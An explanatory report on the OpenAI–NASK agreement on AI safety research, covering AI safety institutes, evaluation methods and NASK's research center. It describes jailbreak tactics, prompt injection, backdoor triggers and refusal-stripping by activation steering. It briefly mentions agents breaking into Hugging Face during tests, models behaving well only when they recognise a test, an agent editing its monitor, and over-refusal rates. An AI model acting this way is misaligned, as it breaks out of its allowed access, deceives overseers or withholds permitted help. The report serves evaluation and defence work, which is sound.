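# The OpenAI and NASK agreement on AI safety research

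## NASK, OpenAI and the work of AI safety institutes

On 23 October 2026 the American AI company OpenAI and NASK, a state-owned research institute in Warsaw, announced that they had signed an agreement to explore joint work on AI safety, security and technical research. OpenAI and NASK's AI Safety Research Center will look at evaluating increasingly capable AI systems, identifying vulnerabilities and strengthening safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *Poland’s NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research* (2026), OpenAI regards the center as Poland's AI safety institute, a type of public body that governments began to set up in 2023 to test advanced AI.

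### NASK

NASK (Naukowa i Akademicka Sieć Komputerowa, or Research and Academic Computer Network) began as a way to get Polish universities online. In 1991 it was a team at Warsaw University that coordinated the universities' networks. Its first satellite link, to Sweden, opened in 1992 and carried 38,400 bits per second, according to ICANNWiki. That is slower than a home modem of the late 1990s. Also in 1992, the team took charge of website names ending in .pl. NASK says it left the university in 1993 and became an independent research and development centre.

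The *Wystąpienie pokontrolne* (2026) from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, a letter reporting on an inspection of NASK's defence duties, gives NASK's legal history. The head of the state Committee for Scientific Research created NASK as a separate body by an order of December 1993. In June 2017 the Council of Ministers made it a state research institute, a status for institutes that do ongoing work for the government. The Ministry of Digital Affairs supervises it, and the minister approves changes to its statute. Its governing bodies are a director, Radosław Nielek, and a scientific council. NASK is therefore independent of OpenAI, but less independent of the Polish government than a court or a university is.

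NASK is a mid-sized organisation. It had 312 employees in 2014 and has since taken on a national school network and absorbed another institute, so the number is probably much higher now. NASK's *Shaping a Digital Future* describes three research divisions and 14 departments, which work on cybersecurity, AI and cloud computing. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave the institute a direct subsidy of 38.65 million zlotys, roughly 9 million euros, in 2025 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2026), up from 34 million zlotys the year before. NASK also earns income by selling telecommunications and security services to businesses.

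NASK's public duties are varied. It still runs the .pl registry and has also handled .gov.pl, the government's domain, since July 2013. It operates the network that gives Polish schools free internet access, takes reports of illegal online content, and builds document management systems for government offices. In October 2025 it signed a letter of intent on the security of Poland's nuclear power programme with the National Centre for Nuclear Research (NCBJ) and the company responsible for the planned plants.

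CERT Polska, NASK's computer emergency response team, carries out the duty that matters most here. When someone breaks into an organisation's systems, such a team works out how the attacker got in, helps to shut the attacker out and warns others who may be next. NASK set up Poland's first in 1996. In 2018 the Act on the national cybersecurity system made NASK one of three national incident response teams, alongside one for the military and one for central government. NASK became responsible for incidents reported by operators of key services, digital service providers and local authorities, and any internet user can also send it a report. Each year CERT Polska (2026) publishes an account of the attacks and threats it has seen on the Polish internet.

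The inspection letter shows that the state takes this work seriously. At the time of the inspection, 61 NASK employees were exempt from military call-up in the event of war, and NASK counts CERT jobs among its key posts. NASK also has a computer system accredited until December 2027 for material up to the Polish top secret level and up to NATO Secret. Some AI tests, such as those on power grid attacks, may draw on knowledge that a government would not give to a company or an ordinary university laboratory. It is unclear whether the AI Safety Research Center uses that system, since the inspectors were looking at defence duties and had no reason to ask.

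### OpenAI and its Polish researchers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its stated mission, which it repeated in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

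Poles have held senior positions at OpenAI since 2015, when Wojciech Zaremba co-founded it. Jakub Pachocki is its chief scientist. In November 2026, he proposed that AI companies voluntarily limit the development of advanced AI until they have stronger safety and monitoring methods (Warsaw Business Journal, *Polish scientist at OpenAI proposes limit to development of AI*, 2026). OpenAI also agreed in December 2025 to buy Neptune.ai, a Polish-founded startup whose software tracks the training of AI models (Notes from Poland, 2025).

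When OpenAI announced the agreement, Tom Duff Gordon, who heads its policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that many Polish scientists "have helped lead OpenAI's own research" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute*). The remark is a courtesy to the host country. It may help explain why OpenAI was glad to have a partner in Warsaw, but it has no bearing on how well NASK can test an AI system.

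### Why states founded AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute, called an AI security institute in some countries, is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. It typically employs machine-learning engineers and specialists in fields such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers give the institute access to a model, sometimes before its public release, and the institute reports its findings to the developer and its own government. When the British and American institutes began this work, they had no power to block a release and depended on companies to give them access voluntarily.

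Governments started founding AI safety institutes in 2023 because they knew too little about advanced AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Within months, developers were telling ministers that future systems might help people build weapons or might escape human control, and governments had hardly anyone on staff who could check these claims. The companies had the models and the computers, and they employed most of the people who understood them. Legislation was slow, and a law that requires safe systems is of limited use until somebody knows how to test for safety.

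The United Kingdom set up a taskforce in the spring of 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan and South Korea followed in 2024. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in its October 2026 announcement OpenAI used a newer name, CAISSI, in which the last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence". Poland came later, with NASK announcing in December 2024 that it was turning its AI division into the present center, according to the OECD.

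One reason for a company to give a public institute access to its unreleased products is the institute's expertise. OpenAI's engineers know their models, but they see much less of how criminals get into a Polish hospital's network, which an incident response team may deal with routinely. OpenAI says its work with the American, British and other public institutes has helped to find and fix vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

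The other reason is credibility, since a company persuades few people by vouching for its own product. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the US institute would get early access to the company's next major model. Critics were then attacking OpenAI's safety practices, and the reporter Zoey Zhu read the offer as an attempt to reassure them. The NASK agreement also came at an awkward time, amid what Reuters' *OpenAI and Poland’s NASK collaborate on AI safety research* (2026) calls "rising incidents of rogue behaviour by AI agents". This motive calls for some caution, because a company gains some credibility as soon as it announces an agreement, before any testing.

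A state mainly wants early warning of what new AI models can do. If a model can break into a common type of office network, the government wants to know in time to warn the offices. It also wants tests that fit its own population. When South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026, one aim was to find a way of assessing AI security that suited the Korean language and Korean society, according to VOI's *South Korea Partners with OpenAI, Joins Global AI Security Club*. Poland has the same interest, and Nielek lists multilingual problems among the center's subjects.

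A government that also hopes for a company's investment has a reason to be lenient with it. The British government's 2025 partnership with OpenAI combined AI security research with plans to use the company's models in public services and to explore investment in data centres, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government signs partnership with OpenAI*.

### Evaluation, red-teaming, vulnerability and safeguard

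Four technical terms come up constantly in this work, and a hypothetical chatbot that answers questions about computers can illustrate all of them. Its maker wants it to explain to a student how a firewall works, but to refuse to help someone break into a hospital's network.

A *safeguard* is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour or misuse of an AI system. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, run a second program that reads the conversation and can end it, employ people to close suspicious accounts, or keep the most capable version from the general public. Developers usually combine several safeguards because each one can fail.

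An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its protections hold. For the chatbot, these are separate tests. To check whether it could break into a hospital's network, testers weaken the refusals that would otherwise hide this ability and give it a practice network to attack. OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. Testers study the chatbot's behavior by watching it in ordinary use and counting, among other things, how often it turns the student away for no good reason. They test its protections by leaving them all on and sending it harmful requests.

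If testers send 500 such requests and the chatbot wrongly helps with 10, its failure rate is 2%, but an attacker can try many times. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent (a trick that works once tends to keep working, and a clumsy request may fail every time), so the exact figure means little. Still, the same chatbot can look safe or unsafe depending on how many attempts the testers assume an attacker will make. In August 2026, NASK (2026) announced that one of its researchers had won a grant of about 1.17 million zlotys to study how to make such tests reliable.

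*Red-teaming* means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an attacker would. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Red-teamers go beyond a fixed list of requests and change their approach when one fails. They may claim to be the hospital's own security staff, split the request into pieces that each look harmless, or ask in Polish.

The testers hope to find a *vulnerability*, a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner meant to prevent. If the chatbot refuses a request in English but complies in Polish, that is a vulnerability. An agent that can read web pages and send email is open to more kinds of attack. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction in a page and wait for the system to follow it. Once the maker has added a safeguard, the testers have to repeat the evaluation to see whether it fixed the vulnerability and whether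 a student asking about firewalls can still get an answer. Even a clean result proves only that these testers found no vulnerability in the time they had.

### Testing AI and using AI to test other software

All of that concerns weaknesses in the AI system itself, but "AI security" can also mean using an AI system to find weaknesses in other software. CERT Polska has done this with OpenAI's models. It found six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik routers, through GTAC, the OpenAI programme that gives selected government bodies access to its cybersecurity models. Because the flaws were in the router software, MikroTik was responsible for fixing them. When a red team talks a chatbot into planning a cyberattack, the chatbot's developer has to fix the problem.

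The repairs also differ. A flaw in a router is generally in particular lines of code, which the manufacturer can rewrite and other people can check. A chatbot's unwanted behavior is spread across a vast number of numerical settings adjusted during training. Further training may stop the chatbot from answering one wording of a request but not a dozen others. Someone who is very good at finding flaws in routers may therefore still have a lot to learn about flaws in chatbots.

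NASK has long worked on ordinary software flaws, and much of that work doesn't involve AI. In November 2026 it launched a platform that pays ethical hackers up to 20,000 zlotys for each flaw they find in selected public websites and systems, from a one-million-zloty fund, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Etyczni hakerzy pomogą znaleźć luki w publicznych systemach* (2026). The number of vulnerabilities that CERT Polska handles had risen by more than 300% in three years. NASK has added OpenAI's models to this work. In July, Rzeczpospolita's *USA otworzyły Polsce dostęp do potężnej technologii AI. Tylko nieliczni ją mają* (2026) reported that NASK was already using one of them, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to look for holes in national systems.

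The two activities overlap in one respect, because a model that can find a flaw in a router for CERT Polska can find the same flaw for a criminal. Testing how well a model finds flaws is therefore also a way to evaluate the danger it poses, and restricting who may use it is a safeguard. As a user of these models, CERT Polska learns something about their abilities that few outsiders know. But using a model to search router code reveals little about how OpenAI trained it or how well its refusals would withstand a determined attacker.

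## What the agreement says and what it leaves open

In its short announcement of 23 October, OpenAI wrote that it and NASK had signed an agreement "to explore collaboration" on AI safety, security and technical research. Under that wording, the two organisations could consider in good faith whether there is something worth doing together, decide that there isn't, and still have kept their agreement.

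The American agreements of 2024 went further. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that the US institute was to get access to new models from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both before and after their public release. If OpenAI released a model without giving the institute early access, officials could fairly complain that the company had broken its commitment. The Polish agreement, as OpenAI has described it, does not require the company to contact NASK before releasing a model.

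Several news reports made the agreement sound firmer than this. Telecompaper's *OpenAI to work with Poland's NASK on AI safety* calls it an agreement "to collaborate". *OpenAI i NASK łączą siły. Wspólnie będą badać bezpieczeństwo AI* (Stasiuk, 2026), in the Polish business daily Puls Biznesu, says the two "will jointly analyse" (*będą wspólnie analizować*) what increasingly advanced models can do and what dangers they pose. This may be just a reporter's shorthand, but Polish readers could easily conclude that NASK is about to test OpenAI's models, which OpenAI has not promised.

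Cautious wording is normal in a first agreement. Before NASK can test an unreleased model, the two sides have to agree on who may see it, whose computers it runs on and what happens if something leaks, so it would be odd to promise tests first.

### The three tasks and the two spokesmen

The cautious verb "explore" also applies to each of the three tasks. Reuters reported that the partners "will explore ways to" carry out evaluations, search for vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards.

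Researchers can explore ways to evaluate AI for years using models that anyone can download, without ever testing an unreleased OpenAI product. That research is worthwhile, and NASK has people who can do it, but it would give the Polish government no early warning about OpenAI's next model.

The second task is ambiguous because the vulnerabilities could be in AI systems or in other software. OpenAI also wants to explore how advanced AI can contribute to "a more secure and resilient digital ecosystem", which would cover CERT Polska's work on routers. The partners could therefore spend two years looking for vulnerabilities in routers and still be working within the agreement. That would benefit Poland, but it would not show whether ChatGPT reliably refuses harmful requests in Polish.

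If NASK finds that a safeguard fails, only OpenAI can repair it. None of the press reports mentions a deadline for OpenAI to fix what NASK finds, or a promise to delay a release in the meantime.

OpenAI identifies the center as Poland's AI safety institute, and Stasiuk describes it as "acting as" one. The center's Polish name is ambiguous because *bezpieczeństwo* means both "safety" and "security". OpenAI translates it as "safety", but the OECD's entry in an international policy database, *Artificial Intelligence Security Research Centre at the Research and Academic Computer Network* (2025), uses "security" and mentions an emphasis on cybersecurity. Readers of the English name "AI Safety Research Center" may expect research on whether AI systems obey their developers, though the Polish name could just as well describe a center that works on protection against hackers.

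Radosław Nielek, NASK's director, called the collaboration "a natural step" for the institute and the center. Stanciuc reported him as saying that combining NASK's research expertise with OpenAI's technical capabilities could help the two better anticipate risks, strengthen safeguards and build public trust in the technology. He also said that nobody can achieve AI safety alone. Such remarks are common when directors sign agreements, but building public trust is an awkward aim for a testing body, which sometimes has to tell the public not to trust a product.

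OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon came closer to describing a check on the company when he said, according to Stasiuk, that Polish scientists and specialists can help test solutions and verify the assumptions behind their safety. NASK would have a serious role if it gets to choose which assumptions it verifies.

### What the partners have not published

EconoTimes noted that OpenAI did not specify a budget, a schedule, initial projects, evaluation protocols or the models NASK will assess. The partners have not published the agreement or said whether NASK will see models before their release and whether it may publish its findings.

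Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement binds either side, how long it runs or what NASK has promised to keep secret. The text may be a two-page letter of intent that would tell them little more, but a confidentiality clause would be important because it would determine what NASK's researchers can tell their own ministry, other countries' institutes and the public. A journalist could request the text from NASK under Poland's law on access to public information, although that law protects trade secrets.

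The budget will determine how many people do the work. The grant NASK won in August for research on reliable safety tests equals about 3% of its 2025 ministry subsidy. With a similar sum, the center could probably run one careful study, but it could not examine every major OpenAI release. OpenAI could easily pay for a larger team, but then the company under test would be paying the testers. If OpenAI instead gave NASK free access to its models and NASK paid its own staff, the researchers would keep their salaries whatever they found, though they could still lose access to the models.

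A timetable matters because AI models go out of date quickly. If NASK needs nine months to arrange a test and OpenAI replaces the model after six, the results will apply to a model that few people still use.

The first projects would show which kind of security the partners have in mind. South Korea's institute and OpenAI said in June that they would exchange technical information and develop a framework for evaluating AI security, according to VOI. That is still vague, but journalists can check in a year whether the framework exists. A Polish equivalent might be a collection of harmful requests in Polish, including slang, for OpenAI to test on each new model. If the partners instead begin with another search for software flaws, the work will go to CERT Polska, and the AI Safety Research Center may have little to do.

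NASK's findings could be very informative or almost useless, depending on the test methods. If NASK runs a test that OpenAI wrote, the result only confirms that OpenAI scored it correctly. If NASK writes its own test and keeps the questions secret, OpenAI cannot train a model to pass it. The findings will also depend on how much access to the model OpenAI gives NASK. A tester with an ordinary account sees only the answers that any customer would see. A tester who can switch off the refusals can measure what the model is able to do, and one who can read the model's intermediate reasoning may find that it behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

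The agreement also leaves open which models will be tested. Tests of the public version of ChatGPT would mainly protect ordinary users, while tests of a specialised cybersecurity model would help the government judge what a well-equipped attacker could do. Neither would cover what happens inside OpenAI before a release. Agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal evaluations, so testing only finished products would have been too late.

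How early NASK gets access to a model determines how much OpenAI can do about a bad result. If NASK reports a serious flaw two months before the launch, OpenAI can retrain the model or hold it back. If the report comes two days before, OpenAI will probably add a quick filter and hope that it works, because the launch date is set and customers are waiting. If NASK gets access only at launch, attackers will have had the model for just as long.

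The right to publish affects everyone who is not a party to the agreement. If NASK ran ten tests and three went badly, a veto over publication would let OpenAI block those three results. The public would then see only the seven good ones and have no way of knowing about the others. Coordinated disclosure, a practice from CERT Polska's own field, is a better model. The finder reports a flaw privately to the maker and publishes the details once a fix is available. For AI, the model would need a fixed deadline, such as 90 days, because a developer may never fix a chatbot's weakness completely and could otherwise delay publication forever by saying it was still working on the problem.

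The most important missing terms are probably NASK's access to models before release and its right to publish its findings. The partners can add money and people later if the work goes well. But if NASK sees models only after the public does and needs OpenAI's permission to report on them, a bigger budget will not make it much of a check on the company.

### OpenAI's case for common standards

OpenAI's stated reason for such agreements is that it wants countries to agree on technical standards for frontier AI. According to EconoTimes, the company argued that if countries tested models, checked safeguards and reported incidents in the same way, they could compare their results more easily and respond better to dangers that affect several of them.

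Safety test results from different teams are hard to compare unless the teams use the same method. Suppose NASK reports that a model wrongly helps with 2% of harmful requests, and Korean testers report 10% for the same model. If their methods differed, readers could not tell whether the model is less safe in Korean or the Korean testers asked harder questions.

OpenAI had set out its plan a month earlier, on 21 September 2026, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It called on the United States to lead other countries in writing standards for frontier models, with special attention to recursive self-improvement (RSI), by which it means AI doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. The company warned that careless RSI could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead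 global AI standards*. It said fully autonomous RSI is not happening today, and it opposed pursuing it until it is safe.

The proposed standards would cover three areas:

- **Measurement.** Companies would measure progress that bears on RSI, and how much of their internal research AI systems carry out on their own.
- **Human oversight.** The standards would specify which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review. An obvious candidate would be an AI agent that starts to edit the program monitoring it.
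- **Incidents.** Companies and governments would classify, track and report incidents on a common scale of severity. An OpenAI official told Axios that this should include incidents in test settings before a model's release as well as those in the real world, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*.

Under the plan, standards would be set through CAISI, the American institute, and through national industry bodies. This work would build on the AI safety institutes of ten countries. Constantin lists Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom, but not Poland. When OpenAI described the NASK center as Poland's AI safety institute a month later, it may have been preparing to add Poland to the group.

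OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to write the standards into law. The company compared this to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority. The aviation comparison holds only in part, because national aviation authorities use the shared standards to certify aircraft and can ground one that fails. OpenAI's proposal has no equivalent of grounding unless a government adds one.

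*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that public institutes are well placed for this work because they are part of government, have technical experts, have a mandate to work with other countries and can bring a country's specialists together. The paper compares three possible groups of countries: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety; those signatories plus China; and a group open to every country. The European Union signed the declaration but Poland did not sign separately, so NASK has an interest in a wide group.

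Common standards would also save a small institute a lot of work. If the British institute has already measured a model's knowledge of dangerous biology by a method that NASK trusts, NASK can spend its time on Polish-language tests that nobody else is likely to run. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI makes a similar argument for a standards effort called Appia, which it says aims to make safety practices compatible across organisations and countries.

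### A developer helping to write its own tests

The obvious objection is that OpenAI would be helping to write tests that it then has to pass. It was involved in several such efforts in the autumn of 2026. Six days before the September proposal, it said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), would be self-regulatory and modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. A week after the proposal, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, with its early guidelines for the safety documents it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a major training run. Curi expected industry recommendations to strongly influence how the United States coordinates with China on AI risk.

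A company can benefit from this without cheating, by influencing what the standards measure. One example is the share of research that AI systems do on their own. If an AI agent designs, runs and interprets an experiment and an employee then clicks "approve", a company that counts the click as human oversight will report a low figure. A stricter definition might put the same laboratory close to full automation. OpenAI has a stake in which definition is used, because the first of its three main goals includes "building an automated AI researcher".

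Thresholds are open to the same kind of influence. OpenAI later proposed that developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed thresholds. It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. The proposal leaves the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and one set high enough would never stop any developer.

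OpenAI's defenders have a reasonable reply. Only a few companies have watched AI systems do large amounts of research, and standards written without them would probably miss important ways in which things go wrong. OpenAI also asked for consultation with academics, independent experts and the makers of open models, and said that the standards should not favour particular companies or countries. Nor is it against all binding rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked the US Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. (Mandatory rules might suit OpenAI quite well, of course, if they rested on standards that it had helped to write.)

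The objection is much stronger for definitions and thresholds than for an incident form. Letting OpenAI help design the form would do little harm, and its experience would probably improve it. Definitions and thresholds determine when a company has to slow down, so the final decision on them should lie with people who don't work for one. It would also help if public institutes ran their own tests outside the common standard, so they could notice when a dangerous model passes the official test. Whether NASK can do this depends on access and publication terms that the partners have not disclosed.

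### Polish reactions

There have been few Polish reactions to the agreement itself. There was more enthusiasm in July, when Poland gained access to OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 Cyber. Interia Biznes' *Polska z dostępem do OpenAI. "Przełom dla polskiego cyberbezpieczeństwa"* has the phrase "a breakthrough for Polish cybersecurity" in its headline and describes Poland as the third country to get the model. In October, Stasiuk quoted only Nielek and Duff Gordon. There seems to have been little or no public criticism, even about dependence on an American company.

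Such a concern would be reasonable, though. OpenAI decides who may use its restricted models, and it can reverse its decisions. The US government might also influence them. In July the newspaper Rzeczpospolita credited "the USA", rather than OpenAI, with opening the technology to Poland. Poland has no special claim on the company either, since OpenAI lists it among eight countries with partnerships under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. If CERT Polska comes to rely on these models every day, NASK will have a reason to avoid annoying OpenAI, and the AI Safety Research Center is part of NASK. The simplest protection is to have more than one supplier. The American institute signed with Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and NASK could do the same, or do more of its work on models that anyone can download.

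Polish readers had also just seen a call for much stricter measures. On 14 October, nine days before the announcement, Nauka w Polsce's *Naukowcy wzywają do utworzenia międzynarodowego ciała ds. nadzorowania zaawansowanej AI* (2026) covered an open letter by about 400 scientists from 21 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They called for an international body to oversee industry-wide standards for containing advanced AI and reporting incidents, with a public register of serious cases. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent supervision. The letter was not about NASK, but its signatories considered voluntary commitments by the industry insufficient, and an agreement to explore collaboration is entirely voluntary.

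OpenAI and NASK do not appear to have published a first project, a test result or the text of the agreement since October. Six weeks is a short time for a state institute and a large company to settle on a project, so it is too early to conclude that nothing will come of the agreement.

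## What NASK's AI Safety Research Center studies

NASK's AI Safety Research Center is almost two years old, and its publications give a fair idea of what it could offer OpenAI. Its researchers have mostly studied open models, which anyone can download, and their most distinctive results concern safety in Polish.

### The center and its official status

NASK formed the center in December 2024 by reorganising its AI division, so the center inherited a lot of work that has little to do with AI safety. NASK's page *AI Safety Research Center* lists five departments under Szymon Łukasik. Four of them work on biometric identification, text analysis, large data sets and medical AI. Only the Department of Security and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence, under Sebastian Cygert, specialises in the safety of large AI models. NASK's news pages call the same department "Safety and Transparency", since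 the Polish word *bezpieczeństwo* can mean either "security" or "safety".

OpenAI's announcement and press reports such as the one by Stanciuc describe the center as the national AI safety institute, but no Polish law or cabinet decision seems to give it that status. In Rada Ministrów's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r.*, a draft AI policy with the resolution's number and date still blank, the cabinet promises to develop the center actively and sets a target of ten research initiatives by 2030. Work on pattern recognition, forecasting or protecting models from attack would count towards the ten. The draft's chapter on security does not give the center the job of testing frontier models before release.

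The center would not supervise AI companies either. The cabinet has approved a bill that gives this task to a new commission, which will inspect companies and take complaints from citizens, according to TVP Info. Germany took a more formal route to an AI safety institute. Its National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to set one up on the British model, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

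Poland was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes either. The encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists the members that leaders agreed on in Seoul in May 2024: the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union. Poland therefore took part only through the EU, and it was still not among the ten countries whose institutes OpenAI named in September 2026. NASK has at least one connection of its own, an agreement with the South Korean institute on joint research, seminars and training for engineers.

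The center can do good research without an official title, but it might need one to see other institutes' confidential test results, since governments usually share them with a body that another government has formally put in charge.

### SAFEAI

In March 2026, Cygert's department began SAFEAI, a project on the safety, transparency and evaluation of large models. NASK's *Safe AI* (2026) gives the project's goals but no results, so the field's standard techniques are the best guide to what the work involves.

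One goal is to detect whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, and NASK wants to catch cases where they used private, copyrighted or test material that they should have left out. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and it tends to give higher probabilities to the words of a text it trained on. Testers can feed it the suspect text, record how well it predicts each word, and compare the result with similar texts that it cannot have trained on, such as articles published after its training ended. They need the comparison because some texts are easy to predict anyway. A model may complete a standard rental contract almost perfectly without having trained on that copy. If a text appeared only once among trillions of words, training on it may raise the probabilities too little to detect.

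The department is also working on *steering*, which means changing a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as it processes a prompt. A researcher can record these numbers for a few hundred harmful requests that the model refuses and a few hundred harmless ones that it answers, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction that roughly corresponds to refusing. Adding some of it during a conversation makes the model more likely to refuse, without retraining. Adding too much makes the model refuse harmless questions or produce nonsense. The same method can also strip the refusals from an open model, because anyone who can add the direction can subtract it.

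A *guard model* is a separate, usually smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Without changing the main model, a developer can run the guard on the user's request, the chatbot's answer or both, and block whatever it flags. This works with any chatbot, even one whose inner workings are secret, but an attacker can try to fool the guard too.

SAFEAI also covers *benchmark contamination*. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well by recalling the answers. According to NASK, many existing benchmarks have lost credibility this way.

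Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and a model can answer 60% of such questions when it hasn't seen them before. Somebody has posted 100 of the questions online with their answers. The model trained on that web page and now gets 95% of those 100 right. Its total is 240 correct answers on the 400 unseen questions plus 95 on the leaked ones, which makes 335 out of 500, or 67%. A rival that had seen none of the questions and scored 64% would rank lower despite being the better model. In general, a leak raises the score by

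c × (m − p),

where c is the share of questions that leaked, m is the model's accuracy on those questions and p is its accuracy on unseen ones. Here that is 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.07, or seven percentage points.

Testers who know which questions leaked can drop them and recover the true 60%. Usually they don't know, so they write new questions of the same difficulty and check whether the score falls. They need a lot of questions, because chance alone could quite easily produce a seven-point gap with 100 new ones but would be much less likely to with 500.

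Contamination of a safety test makes a model look safer than it is. If a chatbot complies with 10% of harmful requests in general but has learned to refuse the half of the test that leaked, its measured failure rate will be 5%. Attackers don't use the test's wording, so they will still succeed 10% of the time.

NASK plans to make SAFEAI's tools freely available. This is good practice for software because other researchers can check it, but publishing test questions makes them much more likely to end up in models' training data, which can make the test unreliable.

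### Eval FM

The grant that NASK announced in August 2026 funds Eval FM, a project led by Cygert. It provides PLN 1,174,946 through SONATA, a programme for researchers early in their independent careers. On 22 October, NASK reported that Cygert had also won a Polityka science award. NASK has published the aims of Eval FM and SAFEAI, but no findings from either.

Part of the project tries to distinguish generalization from memorization. A chatbot may refuse fifty requests to break into a hospital's network because it has learned not to help attackers, or because it has memorized those fifty requests. Testers can tell the difference by leaving one style of request out of the training. For example, they might train the chatbot to refuse plain questions and role-play, then send it the same requests in rhyme. If it refuses 99% of requests in the familiar styles but only 70% of the rhymes, much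 of its apparent caution was memorization.

Cygert's team will also look for *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model during training. An attacker might slip documents into the training data in which a meaningless string of letters always comes before a harmful answer. The finished model then behaves normally until somebody types the string. Ordinary tests will almost never reveal a backdoor, because the testers would have to guess the string, and there are about 309 million strings of just six lower-case letters. Researchers who have the model's weights (the numerical settings that training produced) can instead search mathematically for short inputs that change the model's behavior far more than they should.

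The remaining subject is the loss of safety during *fine-tuning*, when someone trains a finished model further on their own examples. A hospital might fine-tune a chatbot on its patient letters to improve its medical Polish. This changes some of the weights that produce refusals, so it can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if every letter is harmless. Eval FM is meant to develop fine-tuning methods that avoid this. Common remedies are to mix refusals into the new examples or to limit how much the weights can change. With either remedy, the hospital should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

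Poland has a practical reason to care about fine-tuning. According to Science in Poland, the center now coordinates further work on PLLuM, a family of open language models for Polish, and its use in public administration. The cabinet's draft policy sets a target of at least 1,000 public bodies having piloted PLLuM by 2030. If many of them fine-tune it on their own documents, some will probably damage its safeguards without noticing.

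### Attacking ten models in Polish

The center's published papers report results, which its project announcements do not. *Rainbow-Teaming for the Polish Language* (Krasnodębska, Chrabąszcz and Kusa, 2025) tested how easily ten open models give harmful answers in Polish. It adapted Rainbow Teaming, a method for generating varied attacks automatically. For each attack, a program picked one of 14 categories of harm and one of 10 styles, such as role-play or false authority, then narrowed these down using human-checked lists of 278 specific activities and 124 style descriptions. Bielik, a Polish open model, then wrote a question that combined the activity and the style. One example was a question to a political candidate about how to organise vote rigging.

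Bielik also generated harmless questions about the same topics, such as how to prevent a crime. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, filtered both sets, which left 18,656 harmful prompts and 9,724 harmless ones.

The researchers needed the harmless prompts because a low rate of successful attacks proves little by itself. NASK's slide deck *Localizing AI Safety Developing Guard Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Polish LLMs* describes a chatbot that has an attack success rate of 0% but refuses to explain photosynthesis as well as how to make a fake ID.

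| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 7B | 63.8% | 0.5% |
| Bielik 11B | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 21.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| PLLuM (Mixtral 8x7B) | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| PLLuM (Mistral 12B) | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| PLLuM (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| PLLuM (Llama 3.1 70B) | 0.6% | 6.5% |

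PLLuM's developers built it on the foreign models in the table, so it can be compared with them more directly than most models could. Safety training in Polish cut the rate of successful attacks on the large Llama model from 22.3% to 0.6%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 0.4% to 6.5%. A public office would notice if its assistant refused one in fifteen harmless questions on sensitive topics. Bielik, also a Polish model, did worst of all, so fluency in Polish doesn't guarantee that a model is safe in Polish.

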